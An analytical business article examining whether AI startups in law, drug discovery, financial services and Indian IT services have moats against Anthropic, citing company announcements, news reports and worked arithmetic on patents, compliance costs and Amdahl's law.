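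Harvey's most immediate competitor is probably another specialist, Legora. The Swedish company sells to the same large firms and has raised $550 million at a $5.6 billion valuation, according to Sacra. LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026) reports that in October the two released matching products a day apart, after years of accusations that they copied each other. This somewhat supports Amodei's advice not to worry about Anthropic in particular, and suggests that new features don't protect either company much. Harvey's better defence is that 80% of the hundred largest American law firms already use it, and Legora or Anthropic would have to persuade each of them to switch.

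## Biology and drug discovery: specialist knowledge as protection

Biology, the first field Amodei named to Kamath, is a stronger example for him than law would have been. Claude could learn a lot of law in training because law is mostly text, but much of what a drug company needs to know is unknown until someone runs the experiment. Yet by July 2026 Anthropic had bought a small drug company and was developing its own treatments.

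### Amodei's example and his forecast

In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei says that many companies working where biology and AI meet use Anthropic's API for "biological discovery". He says most of Anthropic's staff are AI scientists, product people or people who sell and market Claude, so it would be "really inefficient for us to step into that space and do all that work".

Amodei returned to biology near the end of the interview, when Kamath asked him which industry he would invest in, leaving out any he was involved in. He chose biotech, which he thought was about to have a "renaissance" driven by AI. He would not say whether big or small drug companies were the better investment.

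Kamath asked which part of biotech to watch, and Amodei picked treatments that are "more programmable". Chemists can change a conventional small-molecule drug in a limited number of ways, and improving one property tends to make another worse. A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, so a designer can swap them one at a time and keep improving the result. Amodei also included mRNA vaccines, which carry instructions for the body's cells to make a protein. He was a little less sure about cell therapies such as CAR-T, in which doctors take a patient's cells, genetically alter them to attack a cancer, and put them back.

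Biotech was an odd answer to a question about industries Amodei was not involved in, because Anthropic already worked in the field. It had launched *Claude for Life Sciences*, a version of Claude for biologists and drug companies, the previous autumn. Three weeks before the podcast, Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) covered work with the two leading research organisations and quoted Jonah Cool, a cell biologist who ran Anthropic's life-sciences partnerships. Amodei also had an interest in the forecast, since a biotech renaissance driven by AI would involve heavy use of Claude.

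One early result fits the forecast. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) names six research partners, including Generate Biomedicines, which wants to extend CAR-T therapy from blood cancers to solid tumours. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a Chinese account of the partnerships by 龙, reports that six Generate scientists used Claude Code to redesign part of the therapy's genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and immune cells carrying it made about ten times as many receptors, the proteins that let them recognise a cancer. In laboratory tests, these cells killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

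This is good news for patients if it holds up outside the laboratory, but less clearly so for startups. When a treatment is easier to reprogram, a model can do more of the design, so a company's design skill gives it less protection.

### What a drug company has that Claude lacks

A drug company starts by choosing a *target*, usually a protein it believes plays a part in a disease. It designs molecules to act on the target, makes them, and tests them in cells and animals. It patents the promising ones and tries the best in people, and a regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. The company gains some advantage at each step, but better AI models threaten some of these advantages much more than others.

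Skill in design is the most exposed kind of specialist knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, at least as well as leading human experts. Claude ran free design programs written by other scientists, and Anthropic let it spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. In September 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* announced that Claude had made more than 30 such programs run about four times as fast on average. If that saving applied to the whole bill, $10,000 would fall to $2,500. Anthropic gave the faster code away, so a startup that mainly knew how to run these programs well now has much less to sell.

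Private laboratory data is harder to replace. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on one organ or type of cell, tests millions of candidate molecules at once to see how they spread through a living body. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Manifold had Claude rank targets for its next experiments by criteria learned from Manifold's unpublished results. A competitor can buy access to the same Claude but would have to rank the targets without those results. A better model might predict some of those results without an experiment, which would make old data less valuable. But SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* reports that work on the harder problems, such as what causes a disease and which patients a drug will help, is still at an early stage.

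Owning a laboratory gives limited protection, because outside laboratories will run experiments for anyone who pays. A patent gives more, because it generally lasts 20 years from filing and stops competitors from selling the same invention, however good their models are. But it usually doesn't stop them from designing a different molecule for the same target, which Claude could help them do faster.

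Trial results protect a company best, since they apply to one drug and nobody can compute them in advance. Dataconomy reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said AI could not shorten clinical trials, which take years. It can help plan them. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, another of Anthropic's partners, said that Claude produced a full first analysis of its development options from one prompt, work that would normally take people days.

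Regulators also approve particular products, although Claude can do much of the paperwork. At Enveda, a partner whose manufacturing chemists had spent up to 75% of their time on documents, Claude checked 1,061 pages and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus seven they had missed. People spent less than three hours on the work, down from more than 25. Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, a job that usually takes about three months. This should worry a startup that sells only help with such documents, but not Enveda, because the regulator will still want evidence that its drug works.

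#### Why faster development could make a patent worth more

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, estimates that a finished drug candidate now takes about 12 years to reach approval, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. He said that roughly 40% of that time goes on finding information and running the operation, and that AI could cut both sharply. The rest is biological time, which cells, animals and patients take to respond, and it will not shrink much. Even if AI removed the whole 40%, about seven years would remain.

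Narasimhan also thought the success rate could double from 8% to 16%, mainly through better predictions of which drugs are safe. The table shows what his figures would mean for a company that files its patent when the 12 years begin and gets no extension.

| | Now | On Narasimhan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Time from candidate to approval | 12 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Patent life left at approval | 8 years | 12 to 13 years |
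| Chance that a candidate succeeds | 8% | 16% |
| Candidates needed for one success, on average | 12.5 | about 6 |
| Chance of at least one success from ten candidates | 57% | 83% |

On these figures, a better model would make a patented candidate much more valuable. The company would be twice as likely to get a drug approved and could sell it for about 50% longer before the patent ran out. Competitors would speed up too, so some of those extra years would bring in less money than the early years of sales do now. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board and has reason to be hopeful about its products, but even he estimates that well over half of the timetable would stay the same.

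Costs seem to be falling fastest in early research. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports that in a survey of 80 biotech and drug-industry leaders by the investment bank TD Cowen, AI had cut costs and timelines before human trials by as much as 70%. If the savings are even half that maximum, many more drug candidates will be ready for human trials, and the companies that can pay for those trials will be better placed to choose among them.

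### Divergence Labs and BigHat Biosciences

Two more of Anthropic's partners illustrate these advantages. Divergence Labs is developing a drug for food allergies. IgE, the antibody behind many allergic reactions, sits on immune cells and also floats freely in the blood. Divergence wants to strip it off the cells altogether rather than only neutralise the free IgE. Claude reportedly turned this aim into a detailed plan and then produced about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, working almost by itself.

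In early screening, researchers found three designs that bound to IgE and 20 that stripped it from immune cells. Three of those 20 worked better than the standard drug. If Divergence tested all 35,000 designs, only about one in 1,500 was useful. Any competitor can pay to run Claude for a month, but without test results like Divergence's, it would not know which 23 of the 35,000 designs to keep.

BigHat Biosciences improves candidate molecules by testing them in an automated laboratory and using the results to choose the next batch. With Claude, it tested about 1,010 variants in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reexamined the raw data and changed both the measurements they relied on and the experiments. Binding strength improved more than tenfold in the best variant. One candidate stayed stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped more than 100 times more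 slowly, which matters because clumped proteins make poor drugs.

BigHat would be hard to replace with a subscription to Claude because it keeps the results of every round of testing, including the failures, which scientific papers often leave out. But this advantage lasts only while BigHat continues to test things that other companies have not, and a better-funded competitor could build a similar laboratory.

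All of these results come from Anthropic, which also chose the partners and decided what to publish. Apart from Enveda's, most don't include a comparison with what the same scientists would have done without Claude. None is evidence that a drug works in people. In Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025), Kauderer-Abrams said the first wave of AI-designed drugs was just entering early trials and it was "too early to call it".

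### Selling tools to drug companies

Anthropic can make money from biology without making drugs. On 30 June 2026 it released Claude Science, an app for researchers that searches scientific databases, runs analyses on a laboratory's own computers and has a second agent check the citations and calculations. It came with more than 60 ready-made skills and connections for fields such as genetics and the study of proteins. Anthropic included the test version in its ordinary paid plans, which start at $20 a month.

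This gives drug makers a better tool at a low price, but companies that sell them software face competition from a supplier. pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, which uses the word "commoditisation" in its headline, notes that AI drug discovery was once the work of specialist startups and secretive departments inside large drug companies. Amodei's example did not distinguish between drug makers and the companies that sell them software. A startup that gives biologists an easier way to search papers and run free design programs is close to the wrapper he warned against, and working in biology gives it no special protection.

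Software companies with their own applications and data can still do well. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* quotes Veeva, which sells software to drug companies and combines Claude with its own applications and data. Large drug companies are also buying directly from Anthropic. *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the Danish company Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, and Anthropic also supplies Bristol Myers Squibb and Roche's subsidiary Genentech.

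Anthropic also bought Coefficient Bio to improve these tools. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* relays press reports that Anthropic paid $400 million in stock. Anthropic later confirmed the purchase but not the price. If the reports are right, Anthropic bought expertise it lacked for only about a thousandth of what it was worth when Amodei spoke to Kamath.

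#### The search by 950 agents

Anthropic has also used its models for its own research. According to a September 2026 report described by Sacra, about 950 Claude agents searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. The search helped identify a system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. Scientists are still investigating what the system does.

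The search was cheap by the standards of drug research. At the list price of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most expensive models, 210 million tokens would cost between $2,100 and $10,500, depending on how many Claude read and how many it wrote. A small startup could afford that, so searching datasets that others can also obtain gives startups and Anthropic little protection from competitors. Working out what the enzymes do will take laboratory work. Sacra adds that Anthropic has not separately reported any significant revenue from scientific research, so the value of that business to the company is hard to estimate.

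#### Access to the strongest models

Unlike most of Anthropic's customers, a biology startup may need the company's approval to do its ordinary work. Anthropic restricts what its models will do in biology, with good reason, because knowledge that helps to design a medicine can also help to design a weapon. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets organisations it trusts use its most powerful models under looser limits. A better-known competitor may already have that approval, so founders have a reason to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model, for the tasks it can handle.

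### Anthropic's own drugs

At the Claude Science launch in June, four months after the podcast, Anthropic announced that it would also look for drugs itself. The Decoder reports that the company planned to work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, and only on the stages before human trials. Anthropic expected the experience to help it build better tools for the rest of the industry. Amodei had given a similar reason on Cheeky Pint for making first-party products.

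In September, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, revealed that Anthropic had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it and said the arrangement was typical of a biotech company, with some work done in-house and some at outside laboratories. A spokesperson then said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and would not elaborate. The laboratory is therefore evidence that Anthropic is serious about biology, but not that it makes drugs there.

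The clearest evidence of competition is Anthropic's purchase of Mithril Medicine, made in July and announced in October. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes a company with one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. The venture firm Atlas Venture funded him, part-time scientific advisers supported him, and 11 outside laboratories ran the experiments. Claude helped him plan the experiments, kept track of contracts and progress, and drafted emails. Mithril's two programmes, both for rare inherited muscle diseases, became Anthropic's first drug programmes, and Tranbarger now runs them there.

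In these diseases, muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Mithril's treatment is an antibody meant to reconnect them, with one end for the cell and one for the tissue. It went from an idea to a first test in mice in less than 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the test, compared with one on the highest dose.

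The difference in deaths is weak evidence on its own. If the high-dose group also had eight mice, chance would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in seven. The grip-strength result is more encouraging, but many treatments that help mice fail in people. Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials at the end of 2028 at the earliest, if all goes well. Mithril's candidates are not finished, and even two finished ones would have only about a 15% chance of producing an approved drug at today's 8% success rate.

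Drug development is slow even for companies with money and good models. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has worked for years towards its first human trial and has pushed its target back to the end of 2026. Anthropic started later but has since hired John Jumper, who helped develop AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

#### Competing with customers

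EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that Anthropic could become a competitor to drug makers, but says it is far too early to be sure. Anthropic has chosen to work on neglected diseases, which limits the conflict for now. A company working on food allergies loses nothing when Anthropic works on a rare muscle disease, and Anthropic is not pursuing the kind of profitable product Kamath worried about.

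Customers may worry more about their data. Two people familiar with Anthropic's biology work told Reuters that the company had a trust problem because customers might fear what it could learn from them. Claude Science is built to reduce that risk by keeping large datasets on the customer's own systems and sending Claude only the material needed for each step. But in drug discovery even a small amount of material can reveal a lot, because a young company's most valuable secrets may be the name of its target and the reason for choosing it.

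Amodei's description of his staff is probably still accurate, since most of Anthropic's business is still AI. But the company has since moved into biology, which he said would be inefficient. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that life sciences was already one of its biggest areas of investment, by headcount and resources. Amodei could fairly reply that drugs for neglected diseases were never meant to be an efficient use of money. But that means founders are relying on Anthropic's choice of diseases, which it can change, rather than on its lack of biologists.

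Amodei's advice to have a moat has held up better. It would have cost Anthropic nothing to copy Tranbarger's way of running a company with Claude. It bought Mithril instead, presumably because it wanted the two treatments, the mouse data and Tranbarger himself.

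## Financial services: regulation as protection

Amodei's second example, finance, takes up only three sentences in The Singju Post's transcript. He said it "just doesn't make sense" for Anthropic to learn all the regulation. But he had already recommended Anthropic's own version of Claude for financial services to Kamath.

Both remarks can be true if they refer to different businesses. One is software for people who work in finance, such as a tool that helps an analyst value a company. The other is finance itself, which includes holding deposits, lending, carrying out trades and advising clients for a fee. Governments generally require a licence for finance but not for the software, and Anthropic has kept to software. However, Amodei spoke of "dealing with the financial services industry", which Anthropic had been doing for seven months. His reassurance holds only for licensed work, so it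 offers little to a founder who sells software to banks.

### What an Indian broker has to do

Anyone who trades shares for customers in India must register with the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, and join a stock exchange. Under rules SEBI adopted in 2022, a broker's net worth must reach a fixed minimum or 10% of the average cash it holds for clients, whichever is higher. A broker that holds an average of 5 billion rupees for clients may therefore need a net worth of 500 million rupees.

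The broker must also keep clients' money separate from its own. Outside accountants audit the broker every six months, and other auditors check its trading systems. If it breaks the rules, the exchange can fine it and SEBI can suspend or cancel its registration. Giving investment advice for a fee usually requires a separate registration, with its own qualifications.

Amodei stressed the knowledge this takes, but knowledge is probably the easiest part for a model company to acquire. SEBI publishes its rules, and Claude can read them. The broker's capital and legal responsibility are harder to replace. In February 2025 SEBI made the companies it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, whether they built it or bought it. If a broker's app runs on Claude and gives a customer a wrong figure, the broker answers to SEBI. Anthropic earns the same for the tokens whether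 the figure is right or wrong, which makes supplying the broker look more attractive than becoming one.

### What Anthropic sells to the industry

Anthropic started in financial services with a product for analysts. *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), dated 15 July, describes a package that connects Claude to a firm's own files and to market data from companies such as FactSet and S&P Global. Each claim in Claude's answer links to its source. Anthropic's announcement also includes two customers' own estimates of the gains. Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that Claude had raised its productivity by about 20%, and the insurer AIG said that early trials had cut the time to review new business by more than 80%.

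The same announcement promoted a tool from PwC, the accounting and consulting firm. The tool splits regulations into separate obligations, looks for gaps in a company's compliance and drafts changes to its policies. When Amodei told Kamath that the knowledge needed for compliance was a barrier, one of Anthropic's partners was already selling some of that knowledge in software.

Anthropic also used a startup to show what Claude could do. FundamentalLabs had built a Microsoft Excel agent on Claude Opus 4, and the agent passed five of the seven levels of a financial-modelling competition. Three months later, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Expands Claude AI for Financial Services* (2025), Anthropic released its own Excel add-in. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* describes a sidebar in which Claude reads, analyses and changes workbooks, along with ready-made instructions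 for building valuation models.

That is very close to what Kamath feared. Regulation gave FundamentalLabs no protection, because selling help with spreadsheets doesn't require a licence. But the startup may not have lost customers, and Anthropic may not have copied it, since Excel is an obvious place to put a financial tool.

The largest release came on 5 May 2026. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* lists ten agents, which customers can adapt to their own rules. The agents' tasks include drafting pitchbooks (the presentations bankers use to win clients), checking valuations and closing the monthly accounts. One does *know-your-customer* work, the identity checks banks must make on their clients. It gathers and reviews the documents, then passes doubtful cases to the bank's compliance staff.

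Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, told Axios that he wanted to cut the time it takes to deploy Claude "from months to days" (*Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street*, 2026). Much of a specialist startup's value lies in handling that deployment for the customer. The article also calls Anthropic the dominant AI provider on Wall Street.

The table lists the main releases and, in the last column, some companies that sell similar products. These companies have not necessarily lost business.

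| Date | Anthropic's product | Work it takes on | Similar products |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude for Financial Services | Research across market data and company files | Hebbia |
| October 2025 | Claude for Excel | Building and checking financial models | FundamentalLabs |
| May 2026 | Ten finance agents | Pitchbooks, valuations, accounts, identity checks | Rogo, and startups that automate identity checks |
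| September 2026 | Claude for Financial Advisors | Meeting preparation, portfolio reviews, follow-up | Zocks |
| November 2026 | Personal Finance | Questions about a user's bank and card accounts | Era, Silvia |

Some of these companies are also Anthropic's partners. Claude for Financial Advisors connects to software from Zocks, which makes an AI assistant for financial advisers, according to The News International's *Anthropic's new Claude tool targets financial advisors to streamline compliance* (2026). Partnering with Anthropic has not reassured investors, however. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026) reported that FactSet had supplied data to Claude since 2025 and helped develop one of the plugins released on the day of Kamath's episode. FactSet's shares still fell by as much as 8.1% after Anthropic announced the ten agents, according to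 Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026).

None of these products requires Anthropic to hold a banking or broking licence. Anthropic tells customers that their own staff review and approve Claude's work before it goes to a client or a regulator, so the customer remains responsible for it. Customers have good reason to check. In May, Anthropic's best model for finance got the highest score on a test of financial research tasks run by the independent evaluator Vals AI, but that score was 64.37%, which is too low for a bank to file accounts without review.

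### Era's first six months with Claude

Era, a personal-finance startup, reached Claude's users before Anthropic had a similar product. It became the first personal-finance *connector* in Claude's directory on 8 May 2026, according to a company press release carried by Financial IT, *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory* (2026). A connector lets Claude use an outside company's data and tools. Users link their bank accounts to Era, then ask Claude about them and have it act on the answers. Era's connector also works with other AI systems that support the same technical standard, so the company does not depend on Anthropic alone.

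That independence helped less than Era might have hoped. A week later OpenAI announced a personal-finance tool for ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reports that the tool could connect to more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. In November Anthropic released its own tool, which also uses Plaid. Access to bank data therefore gives a startup little protection, because Plaid sells the same connection to the startup's competitors.

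Anthropic's personal finance tool does not cover the regulated part of financial services. *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) explains that Claude can read a user's balances and up to two years of transactions, but cannot move or invest the money. A user can ask Claude where the month's pay went, or what a credit card has cost in interest this year. Anthropic offers no loans or savings accounts, and did not design the tool to give investment advice.

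In its press release, by contrast, Era promises "automated actions" that produce real changes in a user's finances. Anthropic left that half of the product alone, which fits Amodei's argument. But that half is also the most likely to require a licence or a licensed partner, and if Era relies on a partner, a model company could do the same.

Silvia, a startup run by the crypto investor Anthony Pompliano, serves a different kind of customer. It claims more than 20,000 investors with over $60 billion in linked assets, according to EconoTimes' *Pompliano Says Anthropic Sought Sensitive Details From Silvia Engineers* (2026). That averages about $3 million each, although a few very rich users could account for much of the total. These people probably care more about their investments than their grocery bills. Claude is a weak substitute for Silvia for now because it can see the balance of an investment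 account but not the shares in it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026).

Pompliano also alleges that Anthropic employees sought information about Silvia's product from its engineers. He is a competitor who gains from the publicity, and his account alone does not establish what happened. If he is right, Anthropic was interested in how to build a good product, which has little to do with regulation.

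PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) puts Claude's share of consumers using AI to manage money at 4%, up from 3%, against 15% for ChatGPT. Claude Personal Finance launched too recently to have affected those figures much, but based on them, OpenAI currently looks like a bigger threat than Anthropic to startups in this market.

### Zerodha and the "pipes"

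Kamath's own company, Zerodha, is one of India's largest stockbrokers and is better protected than either startup. ThePrint's *India’s CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* (2026) recounts a thread about this problem that Nikhil's brother and co-founder, Nithin, posted in 2023, three years before the podcast. He expected a "massive shift" in financial services, in which customers might use AI prompts to make their own interfaces. Platforms such as Zerodha would then become "pipes", carrying out orders in the background.

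The small stock-research programs that Nikhil wrote with Claude Code were a step in that direction. Zerodha has encouraged customers to do something similar with Kite MCP, released in 2025, which lets them connect their accounts to Claude and ask about their holdings.

A customer might go further and have Claude show the portfolio, explain a company's results and prepare an order. But only a registered broker can send the order to the exchange, check that the customer can pay and make sure the shares arrive, so the licence protects Zerodha's fee for the trade unless Anthropic becomes a broker or finds another one.

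Regulation does not protect the rest of what Zerodha gains from having customers in its app. The customer no longer sees Zerodha's charts or its suggestions for other products, and may forget which broker they are using. SEBI's rules keep out unlicensed companies, but they do not stop customers from moving to another licensed broker. Hundreds of other companies hold the same registration, and switching becomes much easier if Claude can compare their fees and help with the forms for a new account.

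A broker might earn 2,000 rupees a year from a customer, with 1,400 from trading fees and 600 from other products the customer finds in the app. If the customer moves to Claude and stops buying the other products, the broker loses the 600 rupees. If easier comparison also forces the broker to cut its trading fees by a quarter, it keeps 1,050 rupees, just over half of what it earned before. It could still be a good business, because its costs would be lower if it no longer had to maintain a popular app. But the cheapest and most reliable broker would get most of the advantage.

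Nithin Kamath seems to think his industry has stronger moats than a licence. In a March 2026 post, he wrote that AI would not really help ordinary traders make money, and that the consistent winners were high-frequency trading firms and others that had built "infrastructural and data moats over years". Zerodha's equivalents are a system that works on the busiest trading days and customers who trust it with their savings, both of which a new broker with the same SEBI registration would lack.

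### Licensed partners

Regulation deters startups at least as much as it deters Anthropic. Suppose a licence, audits and two compliance officers cost $500,000 a year. A startup with 5,000 customers paying $20 a month would spend 42% of its $1.2 million annual revenue on compliance. With 500,000 customers, it would spend less than half a percent. At its October rate, Anthropic took in $500,000 every three or four minutes. A founder whose startup grows large enough to absorb the cost has some protection from the next startup, but the cost would not stop a company of Anthropic's size.

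Anthropic has a better reason to stay out of banking: banks are its customers. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude, and adds that Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through it. If Anthropic began to take deposits, those banks would have an obvious reason to move their work to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic also couldn't use money that regulators required it to hold in reserve to pay for computing. These reasons don't depend on what Anthropic's staff know about regulation, and they wouldn't stop Anthropic from competing with a startup that sells software to the same banks.

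Anthropic can also reach people through companies that already have licences. LPL, an American brokerage and advisory company, is making Anthropic's tools available to more than 30,000 advisers, according to InvestmentNews' *LPL, Orion add Anthropic's new AI for advisors*. FIS, which runs technology for thousands of financial institutions, is building an agent with Anthropic to investigate suspected money laundering. FIS expects the time for investigations to fall from days to minutes, and plans further agents for credit decisions and fraud. It already has contracts with those institutions, while a startup selling money-laundering checks would have to win each one as a customer.

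Peter Nolan, who runs Anthropic's business with asset and wealth managers, calls its plugins "building blocks" in The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Bets Big on Wealth Management With New AI Tools*. He says each firm customises them, with its own compliance team in control. The firm supplies knowledge of the rules, much as a legal department supplies Claude with its own contract terms. A startup whose main asset is knowledge of the rules may therefore be selling to customers who already have much of it.

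These partnerships can also strengthen the largest licence holders. Schwab is the only *custodian* (a company that holds clients' investments) in the launch of Claude for Financial Advisors, according to *Claude has entered the chat. Will tens of thousands of RIAs reply?* (Salinger, 2026). A smaller custodian has the same kind of licence, but advisers who use it do not get the same connection to Claude. The article leaves open whether the product is "revolutionary" or "just another integration", and advisers may well decide it is not worth changing custodians for.

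A startup that gets its own licence and builds a good AI product could still do well, since it would not have to share revenue with a bank or broker. It would be safer from Anthropic than Era or Silvia is, at least while Anthropic prefers to sell to licensed companies. But it would compete with every bank and broker that can buy Claude, and many of them can spread the cost of compliance over far more customers.

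The limits on Anthropic's consumer product may not last either. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Invites Banks to Help Shape New Personal Finance Offerings* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked financial firms to help decide how Personal Finance could work alongside them. The company is also exploring work with licensed professionals, but has given no timetable. If a licensed adviser took responsibility for the recommendations, Claude could help users choose investments as well as explain their spending, without Anthropic needing to become an adviser.

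## Indian IT services: relationships, institutions and the physical world

India's big IT services companies have mostly kept their clients in 2026, but they have had to charge less for the same work. Amodei had told Kamath that these companies' relationships and their knowledge of how institutions work would matter more as software became easier to write. So far, these strengths seem to have helped the companies keep clients more than they have helped keep prices up.

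### What the companies sell

The largest Indian IT companies, including TCS, Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro, write and test software for foreign banks, retailers and manufacturers. They also keep old systems running, connect them to new ones, and do back-office work such as paying invoices. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*, a Reuters report from around August, puts the industry's annual revenue at $315 billion. Kashish, who writes for Kamath's company, Zerodha, says that in the traditional model, work that costs $150 an hour in New York goes to engineers in Bangalore who cost a fraction of that. The IT company keeps the difference and grows by hiring more engineers.

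AI threatens this model because clients have usually paid by the hour. Suppose a company needs 1,000 hours to build a system for a bank. It bills $30 an hour and spends $20, so it earns $30,000 and makes a profit of $10,000. If a tool such as Claude Code halves the hours and the rates stay the same, revenue and profit also halve. The company then needs twice as many projects to earn the same profit.

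### Amdahl's law

Amodei's answer was that AI would not speed up every part of the work equally. He mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Say the bank's project takes 1,000 hours, 800 of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding then takes 80 hours and the whole project takes 280, which is about 3.6 times faster. The other 200 hours, spent on work such as finding out what the bank needs and getting its security team to approve the changes, go from 20% of the project's time to 71%. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need those 200 hours, so it could never go more than five times faster.

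Amodei was referring to this remaining work when he said, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that things companies "never really thought of as advantages" would become very important.

He used the same arithmetic later, when Kamath asked what young Indians should learn. Someone who does only 5% of a task, he said, becomes 20 times more productive when AI does the other 95%. That is the maximum, because it assumes AI's share takes no time (1/0.05 = 20). If AI does its 95% only ten times faster, perhaps because somebody has to check the results, the person is about seven times as productive.

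Higher productivity also does not guarantee jobs. If each engineer can do the work of 20 and clients order five times as much software, three-quarters of the engineers are no longer needed.

### Why the bottleneck may not pay

At $30 an hour, the bank's project now brings in $8,400, although the IT company still does everything that AI can't. The company would prefer a fixed price. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized company Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients want the same work for 25% to 30% less. With 30% off, the bank would pay $21,000 for work that costs the company $5,600 plus the AI bill, and the company would make more profit than before.

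That would be a very profitable business until a rival with the same tools offered to do the project for $12,000. The rival would still make over $6,000 before paying for its AI, so a third company could charge even less. Amdahl's law describes which parts of a project take the most time, not who profits from them. The last 200 hours are very profitable only if few companies can do them, but many companies know how to get new software into a bank.

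A bank's own staff know it better than any supplier does. According to Deccan Chronicle, industry executives say they are losing some work altogether because clients now use AI to do it themselves. An IT company's knowledge of its clients may therefore help it compete with Anthropic, but it is much less helpful for keeping work that clients can do themselves.

### The radiologist example

Amodei gave radiology as an example of a job that survived automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Amodei told Kamath that AI had become better at reading scans, but that there were no fewer radiologists, because they now walk patients through their scans.

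He was right about the numbers, at least in the United States. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and vacancy rates were at an all-time high.

His account of the duties is much weaker. Radiologists still read scans, and the doctor who ordered the scan usually explains the result to the patient. A study of Vancouver hospitals published in 2013, before modern AI, found that reading took only a little over a third of radiologists' time, so AI cannot be the reason they spend most of their time on other work. Mousa attributes the strong demand partly to AI performing worse in real hospitals than in tests, and to rules that make it hard to use AI without a radiologist. Doctors also tend to order more scans when reading gets faster.

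If software gets cheaper, clients may order more of it, which could help Indian IT more than the human touch does. Infosys's chairman, Nandan Nilekani, expects companies to build applications they would once have bought, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Prices, sales and hiring in 2026

The clearest figure for prices comes from HCLTech's chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, who estimated in remarks quoted by Kashish that a contract once worth $100 million would now be worth perhaps $80 million. The formula gives a 20% saving if, for example, AI doubles the speed of 40% of the work. That saving is much smaller than the tenfold gain in the bank example.

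Cuts of that size reduce revenue gradually. If contracts last five years, about a fifth of them come up for renewal each year, so a 20% cut on each renewal takes only 4% off annual revenue. A brokerage report covered by The Tribune in April assumed price erosion of 3.5% and found that it appeared first in renewals of large multi-year contracts. In February, Vijayakumar had put the effect on the industry at 2% to 3%, according to Ismail's interview write-up on HCLTech's own website, *AI will reshape IT services, but margins and growth can improve*.

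Some companies are promising clients far more. Mohit Joshi, who runs Tech Mahindra, said rivals were assuming productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years and guaranteeing their prices on that basis. If he meant 70% to 80% fewer hours, AI would have to take over at least that share of the work completely. Joshi called some of this competition irrational. HCLTech says it walked away from deals that would have added at least $1 billion to its bookings.

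The table covers the July–September 2026 quarter. The growth figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026), and the staff figures from Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The AI figures come from Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026) and, for Infosys, from Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026). Each company has its own definition of AI revenue.

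| Company | Growth on previous quarter | AI revenue | Change in staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | 2.3% | $219 million in the quarter | up |
| Infosys | 1.2% | 10.5% of revenue | +4,480 |
| TCS | 0.5% | $3.1 billion annualised, just over 10% of revenue | +4,258 |
| Wipro | 0% | not given | down |

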